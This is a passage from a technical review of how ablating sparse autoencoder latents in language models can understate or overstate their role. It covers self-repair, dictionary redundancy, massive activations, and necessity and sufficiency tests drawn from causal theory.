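Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the changing scale from all four sizes of GPT-2 by replacing the divisor in each LayerNorm with a constant, set to the divisor's average value. Replacing every divisor at once ruins the model, so they replaced them one at a time, fine-tuning after each step and leaving the final normalization until last.

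On filtered text from The Pile, the models without LayerNorm had a cross-entropy loss 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model of the same size. On unfiltered text, the largest one had such high loss on a few sequences that its average loss rose to 130, although its median was close to the original model's.

With a constant divisor, the ratio $S/S'$ is always one and the normalization term disappears. Baroni and colleagues checked this on the attention heads of GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 text sequences. They compared a head's contribution at the clean scale with the change in the logit after subtracting the head's output from the final stream and recalculating the scale. They call the second quantity the "direct effect", although it includes the normalization term. The average difference between the two, as a percentage of the average size of the second, was 49% in the original model,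 zero in the model without LayerNorm, and 58% in a model fine-tuned in the same way but with LayerNorm left in place.

The 49% figure is another sign that normalization matters for attention heads, and it doesn't depend on a cap or on selecting tokens with large direct effects. It isn't directly comparable with the 30% figure because it uses a different denominator and doesn't account for whether the change in scale reduced or increased the loss.

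Baroni and colleagues tested attention heads, but the algebra is the same for a latent. When the normalization divisor is constant, the decoder-to-logit formula gives exactly how much ablating the latent lowers the logit if later components stay at their clean values. Later heads and MLPs can still take over or erase less, so ablating a latent in the middle of one of these models could cause self-repair.

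Removing LayerNorm leaves other nonlinearities in place. Baroni and colleagues also tested a gradient-based method for estimating the effects of replacing activations, using 480 prompts from the Mary-and-John task. Researchers had blamed LayerNorm for many of the method's errors, but the estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm.

Later work doesn't always remove the final normalization, which matters most for compensation. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) fades normalization out during training, but its main version keeps the final one because removing a single operation saves little computation. In such a model, the final scale would still change when researchers ablate a latent.

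Removing LayerNorm also changes the model. GPT-2 Medium became overconfident without it, and the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Ablating its three strongest entropy neurons no longer affected the loss. A latent that acts through the LayerNorm scale would presumably lose its effect too, so ablating it in the modified model would reveal little about its role in the original.

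## What has been measured on latents themselves

The best-known figures for self-repair come from units that are larger than latents or different in kind. McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers, while *Copy Suppression* and Rushing and Nanda measured the effect of losing attention heads. Ahmad and colleagues came closest to studying latents, since most of their units are neurons that each write a fixed vector, as latents do. But the one or two neurons they disturbed in each model account for about half of its decision, and few latents are likely to matter that much.

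Ablating a latent usually changes the residual stream much less than ablating a layer does. If later components respond in proportion to what is missing, the model restores the same percentage in both cases. If they respond only above some threshold, a small ablation may bring no compensation. Ahmad and colleagues measured nearly linear responses, which favor proportional compensation, but their evidence is for neurons rather than latents.

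Latents also differ from attention heads, which are part of the model, in that they depend on the dictionary. Another dictionary trained on the same layer would divide the same vectors differently. Ablating a latent can therefore have a small effect because of how the dictionary divides the vectors, even if later layers don't compensate.

### Four reasons for a small effect

Suppose a model clearly uses a concept on some prompt, but ablating the latent for that concept barely changes the output.

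Another latent in the same dictionary may carry the same content. Dictionaries often divide one concept among several latents, which researchers call *feature splitting*. A small dictionary might have one latent for words that start with S, while a larger one has separate latents for capital and lowercase S. If only one of these fires on a token, ablating it still removes everything the dictionary represents about the concept there. Splitting hides a latent's importance on a token only when several of the latents fire on that same token.

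In *feature absorption*, a general latent does not activate on some tokens because a more specific latent also carries the general information. For example, Chanin and colleagues found a "short" latent that also carries the information "starts with S".

The content may also sit in the reconstruction error, which the experimenter leaves in place. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that this error can be larger than the explained variance suggests. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lies along a single direction, and the dictionaries miss 33% of the rest. They also cite Engels and colleagues, who found that a linear function of the autoencoder's input predicts much of the error, so the error isn't just noise.

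The other two explanations are that later components compensate for the loss, or that no later component used the latent in the first place.

Researchers can test the explanations within the dictionary before they ablate anything. Let $w$ be the direction that a linear probe uses to read the concept from the residual stream. The probe's score then splits exactly into

$$w \cdot x = \sum_j f_j\,(w \cdot d_j) + w \cdot b_{dec} + w \cdot \epsilon(x)$$

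Suppose, with invented numbers, that the score is 10, with 3 coming from the latent under study, 5 from another latent and 2 from the error. Ablating the latent under study reduces the score to 7. Most of the content remains before any later component runs, so the output could change only slightly even without self-repair.

| Reason for the small effect | Observation that points to it |
|---|---|
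| Another latent carries the content | Other active latents supply most of the probe's score in the clean run |
| The reconstruction error carries it | The error term supplies most of the score |
| Later components compensate | The score collapses at the ablated layer, some later components push the output back, and freezing those components makes the damage larger |
| Nothing later reads the latent | The score collapses, but no later component changes its output much, and the latent's direct effect is close to zero |

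More than one of these explanations can apply at once, and a probe may find information that the model doesn't use. Still, the table shows why the size of an ablation effect isn't enough to identify its cause.

An experimenter who measures only one logit could also easily underestimate or miss a latent's effect, because the effect is fairly concentrated. Gao and colleagues ablated the latents active on a token in GPT-2 one at a time and recorded the change in every logit. They scored how widely each ablation's effect spread, from near zero if only a few logits changed to 100% if all changed equally. Latents scored 10 to 14%, compared with 60% for single coordinates of the residual stream and about 64% for random vectors.

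### Single-token latents in six models

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated many latents one at a time. They chose latents that respond to a single word and its close variants, such as "Manhattan" and "MANHATTAN", because it is easy to tell what such a latent detects and to find its counterpart in another dictionary.

They searched through 3.9 million latents from six models (GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) but ablated far fewer. For the ablations, they picked latents whose decoder vectors matched one token's embedding unusually well, which gave them between 1 and 328 latents per layer.

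The dictionaries come from three families. The public GemmaScope dictionaries for Google's Gemma models form one family, together with an older set for GPT-2. LlamaScope covers the Llama and DeepSeek models. The third family consists of BatchTopK dictionaries that independent researchers trained for two of the Gemma models. (BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens instead of a fixed number on each token.)

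Cho and colleagues left the reconstruction error in place when they ablated a latent, and measured the average change in the logit of the latent's own token over all the positions where the latent was active in 4,096 short stretches of web text. For comparison, they ablated latents with similar activations that were not specific to a single token.

In 178 of 208 layer conditions, the target logit fell significantly more than in the comparison group. Each condition is one layer of one model with one dictionary. Of the 30 exceptions, 24 were in Gemma-3-1B. The table omits GPT-2 Small, for which Cho and colleagues tested only one layer.

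| Model and dictionary | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in target logit | "Recovery" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | −0.002 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.005 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | −0.006 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B, GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | −0.003 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.027 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.374 | 98% |
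| DeepSeek-R1-8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.003 | 96% |

Ablating a latent reliably lowers its token's logit, but usually only slightly. Outside Llama-3.1-8B, the median change is less than 0.03. Ablating latents for numbers and digits had a larger effect, lowering the logit by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.06 for ordinary nouns.

The target logit is also an odd measure. A latent for "Manhattan" mostly fires where "Manhattan" has just occurred, and the logits there predict the next word, which is rarely "Manhattan" again. The result shows that the latent raises its own token's logit at that position, but not that the model needs the latent to predict well.

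The effect of ablating a latent depends on its layer, at least in the Gemma models. With GemmaScope dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, the average drop grew from 0.02 logits in the first quarter of the layers to 0.26 in the last. With BatchTopK, it grew from 0.006 to 0.18. But when Cho and colleagues applied the logit lens at each later layer, they found that early ablations caused 4 to 16 times as much total disturbance in those layers as late ablations did. They conclude that early latents mainly affect the layers that follow, while late latents affect the output directly.

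Part of that ratio may come from the number of later layers each latent can disturb. In a 26-layer model, a latent in the first quarter has on average more than 20 later layers, and one in the last quarter has only two or three, so the total over layers would differ even if the disturbance per layer were the same. The pattern at the output also doesn't hold in Llama-3.1-8B, where the average drop was largest at layer 1, at 1.83 logits, and was only 0.11 by layer 30.

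When ablating an early latent disturbs many later layers but hardly changes the final logit, self-repair is only one possible explanation. The model has to turn information about the current word into a prediction of the next one, so much of what the latent wrote may never reach its own token's logit, even in the clean run. Comparing the drop in the logit with the latent's direct effect would at least show whether later layers had offset part of that effect, but Cho and colleagues don't report direct effects.

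### The recovery measure

With LlamaScope dictionaries, the study found that the target token returns to within twice its earlier rank 96 to 98% of the time, but the measurement rules out self-repair as the explanation.

Cho and colleagues use the logit lens to convert the residual stream at the ablated layer into token scores, both for the intact stream and right after the subtraction, and compare the target token's average rank in the two. They count the latent as recovered if the new rank is no worse than twice the old one, with some extra allowance for tokens that already rank near the top. No later attention head or MLP has run at that point, so "recovered" means that the ablation didn't move the token's rank far, rather than that later components compensated for it.

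Cho and colleagues interpret a high score as local redundancy, meaning that other latents carry the same content. But the reconstruction error could also be keeping the token's rank stable, or the latent may have contributed little to the token's score at that layer and needed no replacement. A token can also fall from rank 3,000 to 6,000 and still count as recovered.

In the comparison group, made up of latents with no special relation to the target token, at least 99.96% counted as recovered after ablation. Those latents were irrelevant to the token, not redundant, so the measure can't distinguish between compensation, redundancy and irrelevance.

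Llama-3.1-8B has the highest recovery of all the models, but also by far the largest median drop in the final logit. If its dictionaries held spare copies of the content, the final logit should hardly have fallen.

How Cho and colleagues chose the latents may explain this better. They looked for decoder vectors that match a token's *input* embedding. Gemma-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so subtracting such a vector directly lowers the token's logit-lens score. Llama-3.1-8B has a separate unembedding matrix, so the subtraction could leave the score almost unchanged at that layer but lower the logit later, once other components have run without the subtracted information. That would be the opposite of self-repair. This explanation fits the numbers, but nobody has tested it. If it is right, the high recovery comes from the model and not from the dictionary family. The study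 can't separate the two, because it used LlamaScope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B and used no other dictionaries on those models.

Comparisons within one model are better evidence about dictionaries. At layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, ablating a latent for the token "al" (as in "et al.") lowered the token's logit by 0.38 with the GemmaScope dictionary and by 2.72 with the BatchTopK dictionary. The model is the same, so the difference must originate in what each ablation subtracts.

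Cho and colleagues also compared four dictionaries of equal size for layer 1 of the same model, which allowed 25, 50, 75 or 100 latents to be active on each token. The average drop in the target logit was 0.152, 0.094, 0.060 and 0.036, respectively. One would expect this if the same content were spread over more latents. The pattern did not hold for dictionaries with a different activation function, JumpReLU, whose average drop was about 0.04 whether 14 or 95 latents were active.

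### The same latent in different contexts

If a latent acted only through its direct effect, ablating it would shift the logits in the same direction on every prompt. The latent's activation and the final normalization scale vary with context, but they change only the size of the shift.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested how often this happens. They ablated latents after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at the position where the model gives its answer, using three types of dictionary with about 65,000 latents each. For each latent, they collected the logit changes from up to 64 contexts and compared them in pairs:

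$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_k)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in all the logits in context $i$, and $n$ is the number of contexts. A score of 1 means the direction of the change is the same in every context. A low score can mean the effects are scattered, cancel out, or fall into a few distinct groups, so Hoang and colleagues used further tests to tell these patterns apart.

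Both runs used the autoencoder's reconstruction without its error term, so the error term could not have carried the content. But this means the model ran on an imperfect copy of its own activations, so the effects may differ from those of an ablation in the intact model.

One group of latents in the study came from a factual task, naming the country a city belongs to. The other came from tasks the model has to solve from the prompt, such as repeating a word from earlier in the text or applying an invented rule.

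Of the 10,632 factual latents with enough usable contexts, only 25 pushed the logits in one consistent direction. More had effects that varied along a few directions: 14% with a ReLU dictionary, 30% with a nested version of BatchTopK and 36% with TopK. Most of the rest either had scattered effects or fit none of the categories.

The latents from the prompt-based tasks were even less consistent. Hoang and colleagues made 239 selections across the tasks and dictionaries, sometimes selecting the same latent for several tasks. Three selections showed a single direction, three showed a small set of directions, 74 had scattered effects, and the remaining 159 fit no category. Scattered effects make sense for a latent that helps the model copy words, since the logit it should raise depends on which word the model is copying. Removing these latents in groups did lower accuracy, so a scattered effect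 doesn't mean that a latent is useless.

Because the direct effect always has the same direction, the variation must come from later components or from normalization. The direct effect therefore rarely dominates for latents in the middle of this model. But the later response could be any mixture of compensation and the effects of components that pass on the latent's information, and the study doesn't separate the two. The counts also depend on cutoffs that Hoang and colleagues chose, and when only direction is counted, tiny effects count as much as large ones.

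These results make it risky to generalize from one prompt. Removing a latent may barely change the output in one context but change a different set of logits in another, whether or not anything compensates for the removal.

### The same ablation with another dictionary

An autoencoder's weights start out random, so training with a different seed gives a different dictionary. Delisle and Tan cite a study by Paulo and Belrose in which two dictionaries for Llama-3-8B shared only about 30% of their latents. If the effect of ablating a latent reflects something about the model, ablating its closest match in another dictionary should have a similar effect.

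Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, which are vision encoders and not language models. Li trained five dictionaries in each of three settings and paired each sampled latent with its match in each of the other dictionaries. Ablating the latent changes the encoder's output by $\delta$, and ablating its match changes it by $\delta'$. The pair passes if

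$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} \leq 0.25$$

where the sums run over 500 images. A match that changes the output in the same direction but only half as much just passes.

Li tested whether ablations carried over in 2,560 pairs per setting. The pass rate was 12% at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a dictionary half as large. None of 4,608 pairs passed when Li paired latents with the wrong partners, so the matches are far better than chance.

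Later layers account for little of this disagreement. Li also compared the vectors that the two ablations subtract at the edited layer and used the same cutoff of 0.25 to predict which pairs would pass. The prediction was wrong for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. When ablations in two dictionaries subtract nearly the same vectors, they almost always have similar effects on the encoder's output. One pair remained an exception on new images, with a difference of 0.18 at the edited layer and 0.45 at the output.

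That consistency is reassuring, but it doesn't measure self-repair. If later layers restored half of what an ablation removed, they would probably also restore half for a good match, so the pair would still pass.

Splitting doesn't explain most of the failures either. If a latent had split into several in the other dictionary, removing the right combination of them should have the same effect as removing the original. Li fitted a weighted sum of all the latents in the other dictionary to each original latent's contribution. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 poorly matched pairs, and at most 11 of them passed with this fit. The fit can fail for other reasons, and language models may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that every missing latent has been split into others.

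### Effects that are too large

Compensation makes an ablation understate what a latent did, but Delisle and Tan found that ablation can also overstate it. They trained pairs of dictionaries with different seeds for ten language models, ranked the latents by how much ablating each one raised the prediction error, and checked whether the top 50 had close matches in the other dictionary. For GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 had no close match, compared with about 27 in a random sample of 50. In seven of the ten models, the latents that seemed most important were less likely to have a match than latents in the dictionary as a whole.

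They trace this to *massive activations*, extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream. Because of these values, one direction accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. A TopK dictionary can build that direction from several latents that each point only partly along it, as long as their components in other directions cancel out.

For example, let $u$ be the dominant direction and $v$ a direction at right angles to it. Latents A and B have the decoder vectors $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$, and both have activation $a$. Together they write

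$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{2}}(u+v) + \frac{a}{\sqrt{2}}(u-v) = \sqrt{2}\,a\,u$$

The stream has no component along $v$. Ablating A leaves $\frac{a}{\sqrt{2}}(u - v)$, which has half as much of $u$ as before and a new component along $-v$. If that new component disrupts later layers, the ablation causes damage that has little to do with anything the model was using.

To find which part of a latent causes the damage when it is removed, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 latent outside the dominant direction. Across four models, this alone caused 88 to 100% of the original damage, which is consistent with broken cancellation. In GPT-2, they also trained dictionaries with a small penalty on large activations, which discourages this kind of cancellation. The share of top-50 latents with a match rose from 6% to 95%, while reconstruction quality barely changed. Because the model was the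 same, the original ranking must have come largely from the dictionary.

The problem doesn't affect every model or dictionary. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where a single direction accounts for less of the variance, 87% and 92% of the top latents had matches. The latents responsible make up only about 1% of a dictionary, but in the most affected models they are concentrated at the top of the ranking, where researchers look first.

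A latent like A could also distort a measurement of self-repair. If later components reduced the unwanted effect of $-v$, they would be correcting damage the ablation introduced, but the standard formula would count this as compensation for a lost contribution.

### The missing comparison

Cho and colleagues measured the drop in a logit for thousands of single latents, as Liu and Deng did for token-promoting latents in Gemma-2. Calculating self-repair also requires each latent's direct effect, which takes only one extra dot product per token. Nobody seems to have published both measurements for single latents in a way that gives the amount of self-repair, though a thorough search might turn up an example. It isn't known whether the typical figure for a latent is close to the 70% for Chinchilla's middle layers or close to zero.

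An average over a dictionary would have to leave out nullspace latents and latents with direct effects near zero, because percentages of the direct effect are misleading for both.

There is a similar gap in the evidence on whether later layers restore a missing feature itself, a question McGrath and colleagues left open. Researchers could test this by ablating a latent and checking whether the matching latent in a later layer's dictionary still fires. Matching latents often exist. Cho and colleagues compared decoder vectors across the layers of GPT-2 Small and found that most latents at layer 0 have no close counterpart at layer 1, but after the first few layers, 60 to 70% persist from one layer to the next. They made this comparison without ablating anything, and in their ablation experiments they examined later layers with the logit lens, not with those layers' dictionaries.

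Such an experiment would need a control for redundancy. The residual stream carries a latent's vector forward, so a matching latent in the next layer may fire simply because the vector is still there. Subtracting the vector should weaken the matching latent's activation. If that latent stays active, a component in between may have restored the feature, or other latents and the reconstruction error may already have been supplying enough of it. Applying the later dictionary's encoder to the residual stream right after the subtraction, before the next attention layer runs, would give a rough estimate of how much of the feature remained. If the matching latent is inactive there but active a layer later, a component in between has written the feature back.

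## What a necessity test can and cannot establish

Researchers who ablate a latent and see almost no change in the output often reason like this:

1. If the model uses the latent on this input, removing it changes the output.
2. Removing it doesn't change the output.
3. Therefore the model doesn't use the latent on this input.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion can be false only if a premise is false. Poor measurement can make the second premise false, for instance when an experimenter tracks one logit but the ablation changes others. The first premise can be false even with perfect measurement.

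That premise treats use as a *but-for* relation, meaning that the output would have been different without the latent. Courts use the same test, and the philosopher David Lewis based a theory of causation on it in 1973. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers take this theory for granted and often ignore its pitfalls. Lewis later noted that but-for dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. An ablation that leaves the output unchanged therefore shows that the output didn't depend on the latent, but the latent may still have been one of the causes.

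### Four small cases

Suppose two latents are active, and a later neuron adds 2.0 (an invented number) to the right answer's logit as long as at least one of them is active. Neither latent promotes the answer directly. Ablating one leaves the neuron on, so the logit doesn't change, but ablating both lowers it by 2.0. Self-repair is also zero when only one latent is ablated, because no later component changes its output, so a researcher who checked for self-repair would not detect this redundancy.

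Suppose a latent adds 2.0 to the logit directly. A later head adds nothing while the latent is active, but adds 1.8 when the latent is ablated. Ablation therefore lowers the logit by 0.2.

The model could instead have an eraser in place of that backup head, meaning a neuron that reads the latent and subtracts 1.8 from the logit. Ablating the latent would then remove both its contribution of 2.0 and the neuron's −1.8, so the logit would again fall by 0.2.

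Finally, suppose that the latent is active only on a name early in the sentence, and that a later head reads it and adds 2.0 to the logit at the final position. The latent has no direct effect at that position, but ablating it lowers the logit by 2.0.

| Case | Direct effect | Change in logit after ablation | Clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable latents | 0 | 0 | A neuron adds 2.0 and needs only one of the two latents |
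| Backup | 2.0 | −0.2 | The latent adds 2.0 and the backup adds nothing |
| Eraser | 2.0 | −0.2 | The latent adds 2.0 and the eraser subtracts 1.8 |
| Relay | 0 | −2.0 | A head reads the latent and adds 2.0 |

The first premise holds for the relay, fails for the interchangeable latents, and nearly fails for the backup. Whether it holds for the eraser depends on what "use" means.

As in McGrath and colleagues' toy model, the backup and the eraser have identical effects, and only the later component's output on the clean run distinguishes them.

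These cases aren't equally realistic. Backups and erasers exist, at least for attention heads and neurons. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown truly interchangeable components in a large language model, because the effects of components that push the same way usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. Removing one of two interchangeable latents makes no difference only if some later component saturates, like a neuron whose response levels off once either latent is active.

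The model's choice of word is less sensitive to ablation than its logits are. If the correct word's logit leads by 3.0 and two latents each add 2.0 to that lead, removing one leaves a lead of 1.0 and the same word, while removing both changes the word. An experimenter who ablates the latents one at a time and scores only whether the answer is correct would conclude that neither matters.

Relays are common among latents. Many of those that Guo and colleagues studied affect the answer without ever firing at the final position. Mean ablation hides this pattern because it sets a latent to its average activation even where the latent was inactive, including at the final position. This creates a direct change unrelated to what the latent did in the clean run.

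### Compensation misleads only about some questions

Rushing and Nanda ask what the "true effect" of a component is if it has a large direct effect but later components fully make up for its loss. Whether the component counts as irrelevant, or as important but compensated for, depends on what the researcher wants to know.

If someone plans to switch the latent off permanently, the total effect of −0.2 is the right measure of how the output will change. This holds for both the backup and the eraser, because the total effect includes the later response, which will also occur.

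Finding where the answer came from requires looking at the clean run. In the backup case, the latent supplied 2.0 logits, and the total effect understates this by a factor of ten. In the eraser case, the latent and the response it triggered together added only 0.2 logits. The total effect correctly measures that net contribution, while the direct effect overstates it by a factor of ten. The same gap between the two measures is therefore a reason to distrust the ablation result in the backup case and the direct effect in the eraser case.

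Even under erasure, the net contribution to one logit may not capture all of a latent's effects. A neuron that cancels the latent's effect on "Mary" doesn't necessarily cancel the rest of the latent's decoder vector, so the latent may still affect other tokens or later layers.

If Ahmad and colleagues are right that most compensation occurs because ablation releases opposition already present in the clean run, ablation is a better guide to a component's net contribution than one would expect from the name "hydra effect". But for counterweights that already support the answer in the clean run, the total effect still understates what the ablated component supplied.

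### Actual causation

McGrath and colleagues similarly ask whether the responsible component is the layer that had the effect in the intact network or the circuit that compensates after the ablation. They suggest that Joseph Halpern's work on *actual causation* might help. Actual causation concerns particular events, such as whether faulty brakes caused yesterday's accident, rather than general claims, such as that smoking causes cancer. Whether a latent produced the answer on one prompt is a question about actual causation.

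*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses a standard example of what philosophers call *preemption*. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. The but-for test wrongly implies that Suzy's throw didn't cause the bottle to break, because the bottle would have broken without it.

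Halpern's solution is to hold some facts fixed. A cause $X$ and an outcome $\varphi$ must both have occurred, and there must be some set of other variables $W$ for which

$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\ \neg\varphi$$

The formula means that if $X$ had a different value $x'$ while $W$ kept its actual value $w$, the outcome would not have occurred. A last condition excludes superfluous parts, so the combination of dropping a cigarette and sneezing isn't a cause of a fire. If $W$ is empty, the formula is the but-for test.

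Billy's rock didn't actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because the outcome doesn't depend on it whichever facts we hold fixed.

Mueller classifies backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption, and Halpern's definition works well for the invented backup case. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.0 in the clean run. Removing the latent leaves a lead of 0.8. Removing it while holding the backup at its clean output of zero changes the lead to −1.0, so the model answers wrongly. By Halpern's definition, the latent is an actual cause of the right answer.

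In the eraser case, removing the latent while holding the eraser at −1.8 also lowers the lead from 1.0 to −1.0. Under the definition, the latent is therefore a cause of the right answer, even though the model would have answered correctly without it, because the eraser would have had nothing to erase.

Halpern gives an example with this structure, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. With the poison held in place, survival depends on the antidote, but it seems odd to credit the bodyguard with saving the victim. Halpern says that the definition alone arguably gives the wrong answer, and adds a condition about which alternative situations are normal enough to consider. That condition is hard to apply to a network, because it is abnormal both for an eraser to subtract 1.8 with nothing to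 erase and for a backup to stay inactive when it would usually compensate.

Holding later components fixed can reveal a contribution that compensation hid. To tell whether those components compensated by taking over the latent's role or by reducing their usual erasure, the researcher also needs the clean-run values.

Under Halpern's definition, neither of the interchangeable latents is a cause by itself, because removing one changes nothing no matter what is held fixed. Only the pair is a cause, and each latent is *part of a cause*. Other definitions count each latent as a cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes one in which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that suffices for the outcome. Each latent would qualify, because either one is enough to switch on the neuron.

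The result of a necessity test also depends on which variables the researcher includes. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) notes that an event can be a cause in one causal model and not in another. This matters for latents because the dictionary supplies the variables. If one dictionary has a single latent where another has two interchangeable ones, the single latent passes the but-for test and neither of the two does, even though the language model is the same. Researchers have started to apply Halpern's definition to neural networks, but *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) looks for causes among a network's inputs, where choosing the variables is easier.

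### Testing for sufficiency

Ablation tests necessity. To test *sufficiency*, an experimenter runs the model on another prompt where the latent is inactive, sets the latent to its value from the clean run, and checks whether the original answer returns. With the two interchangeable latents, restoring either one recovers the full 2.0, so this test identifies both.

Restoration misses cases where the neuron needs both latents to be active. Restoring only one then does nothing, whereas ablating either one removes the full 2.0. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this arrangement an AND gate, and one where either input is enough an OR gate. They argue that ablation can't recover all the inputs to an OR gate, and that restoration can't recover all the inputs to an AND gate. In their experiments, OR gates typically connected backup paths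 for the same function, while AND gates often connected different functions that the task needed.

A null result is no easier to interpret in a sufficiency test than in a necessity test. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, gives the example of copying an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the output doesn't move toward "Paris", the paper's explanation is that "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere". That may be right, but the activation could also carry the information and change the output only when combined with a second activation that the experimenter didn't copy.

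Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out how far the two tests can disagree. Let $Y_{11}$ be the logit in the clean run and $Y_{00}$ the logit on the other prompt. $Y_{01}$ is the clean run with the component's value taken from the other prompt, and $Y_{10}$ is the run on the other prompt with the component's clean value. Ablation measures $Y_{11} - Y_{01}$ and restoration measures $Y_{10} - Y_{00}$. The difference is the *interaction*:

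$$\text{interaction} = Y_{11} - Y_{01} - Y_{10} + Y_{00}$$

If two latents are interchangeable, the interaction is 2 − 2 − 2 + 0 = −2. If the neuron needs both, it is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +2. The ablation effect understates what a component can do alone when the interaction is negative and overstates it when the interaction is positive.

On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that negative interactions keep ablation from detecting the backup name movers. Restoration had trouble detecting other heads. For example, the heads that detect the repeated name had almost no effect when restored alone, because they matter only when other heads are also active.

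Although a latent writes much less than a layer, its interactions with other components can be just as large relative to its own effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that an interaction shrinks as the ablation changes the component less. But when the change is small, the component's own effect shrinks at about the same rate.

### Effects on later latents

The argument at the start of this section is only about the output, but a latent can affect a later latent without measurably changing the output. Mueller uses an example from philosophy to show that dependence at each step doesn't guarantee dependence from beginning to end. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because of ducking. The hiker's survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have survived if it had never moved.

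A researcher who keeps only the latents that affect the final answer can miss how the model builds them. Marks and colleagues traced how Pythia-70M continues a numbered list such as 1, 2, 3. One important latent in layer 3 responded to sequences that go up step by step, but their circuit showed nothing leading into it. Mueller reran the method with that latent's activation as the outcome instead of the next-word logits, and found earlier latents, some for specific numbers, then some for lists of numbers, then some for increasing lists. This is only one example, and some of these latents, such as ones for citation numbers in square brackets, may have more to do with the chosen texts than with counting.

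### From a large effect to use

Inferring causation from a large ablation effect is safer than ruling it out from a small one, because dependence is enough for causation. If the output changes a lot when an experimenter subtracts a latent's vector, the output depended on that vector. But this doesn't show that the model used the concept in the latent's label, since the vector may carry other information, as with the "short" latent that also carried the first letter. It also doesn't show that the latent was contributing anything useful, because the ablation may have broken a cancellation between latents, as in Delisle and Tan's dictionaries.

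The size of the effect also depends on what the rest of the model does after the removal. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small, the gap between the two names fell by 3.68 logits. Replacing only the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered it more. Leaving the other 118 heads on increased the drop, so the larger drop doesn't measure only what the 26 heads contributed.

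### States the model never meets

Rushing and Nanda raise a more basic objection to ablation. It can produce internal states that no input would produce, and the model was never trained to respond sensibly to them. They first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but the part due to normalization turned out to be a side effect. Other kinds might be equally uninteresting.

The objection applies to both inferences, because a large effect could be a breakdown that would never happen in normal use, and a small effect could reflect a compensating response that ordinary text never triggers.

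Ablation can produce activations that a model never normally has, and this risk depends on the unit being ablated. Mueller repeats an example from Neel Nanda in which the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle. Mean ablation moves them to the center, where they never normally are. Mueller warns against zero ablation but makes an exception for sparse autoencoders, because their latents are usually zero. Setting a latent to zero may still produce an unusual combination with the latents that remain active.

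The model's response to an ablation is a fact about the model, no matter how unnatural the ablated state is. For engineers who want to disable a latent in a deployed system, that state is the one that matters. The objection that it is unnatural matters more to researchers who want to explain ordinary behavior, but it doesn't affect everything they measure. They calculate the latent's direct contribution to the logit from the clean run alone, so the effects of an ablation can show that this figure is incomplete, but not that it is wrong.

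### Does partial repair change the ranking?

Circuit researchers can reply that they only need to know which components are important enough to include, not the exact size of each effect. Rushing and Nanda point out that importance is heavy-tailed, meaning a few components matter far more than the rest. If one component contributes 3.0 logits and most contribute 0.05, self-repair that restores 70% of the largest contribution still leaves a measured effect of 0.9 logits, and that component still ranks first.

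Suppose that latent $i$ contributes $a_i$ and that later components restore a fraction $r_i$ of it. Ablation then measures $a_i(1 - r_i)$, and latent $i$ still ranks above latent $j$ if

$$\frac{a_i}{a_j} > \frac{1 - r_j}{1 - r_i}$$

If the model repairs 70% of the effect of ablating $i$ and none of the effect of ablating $j$, $i$ falls below $j$ in the ranking only when $i$ is less than about 3.3 times as important as $j$. At 98% repair, $i$ has to be more than 50 times as important to still rank higher. If the model repairs the same fraction for every latent, the ranking doesn't change.

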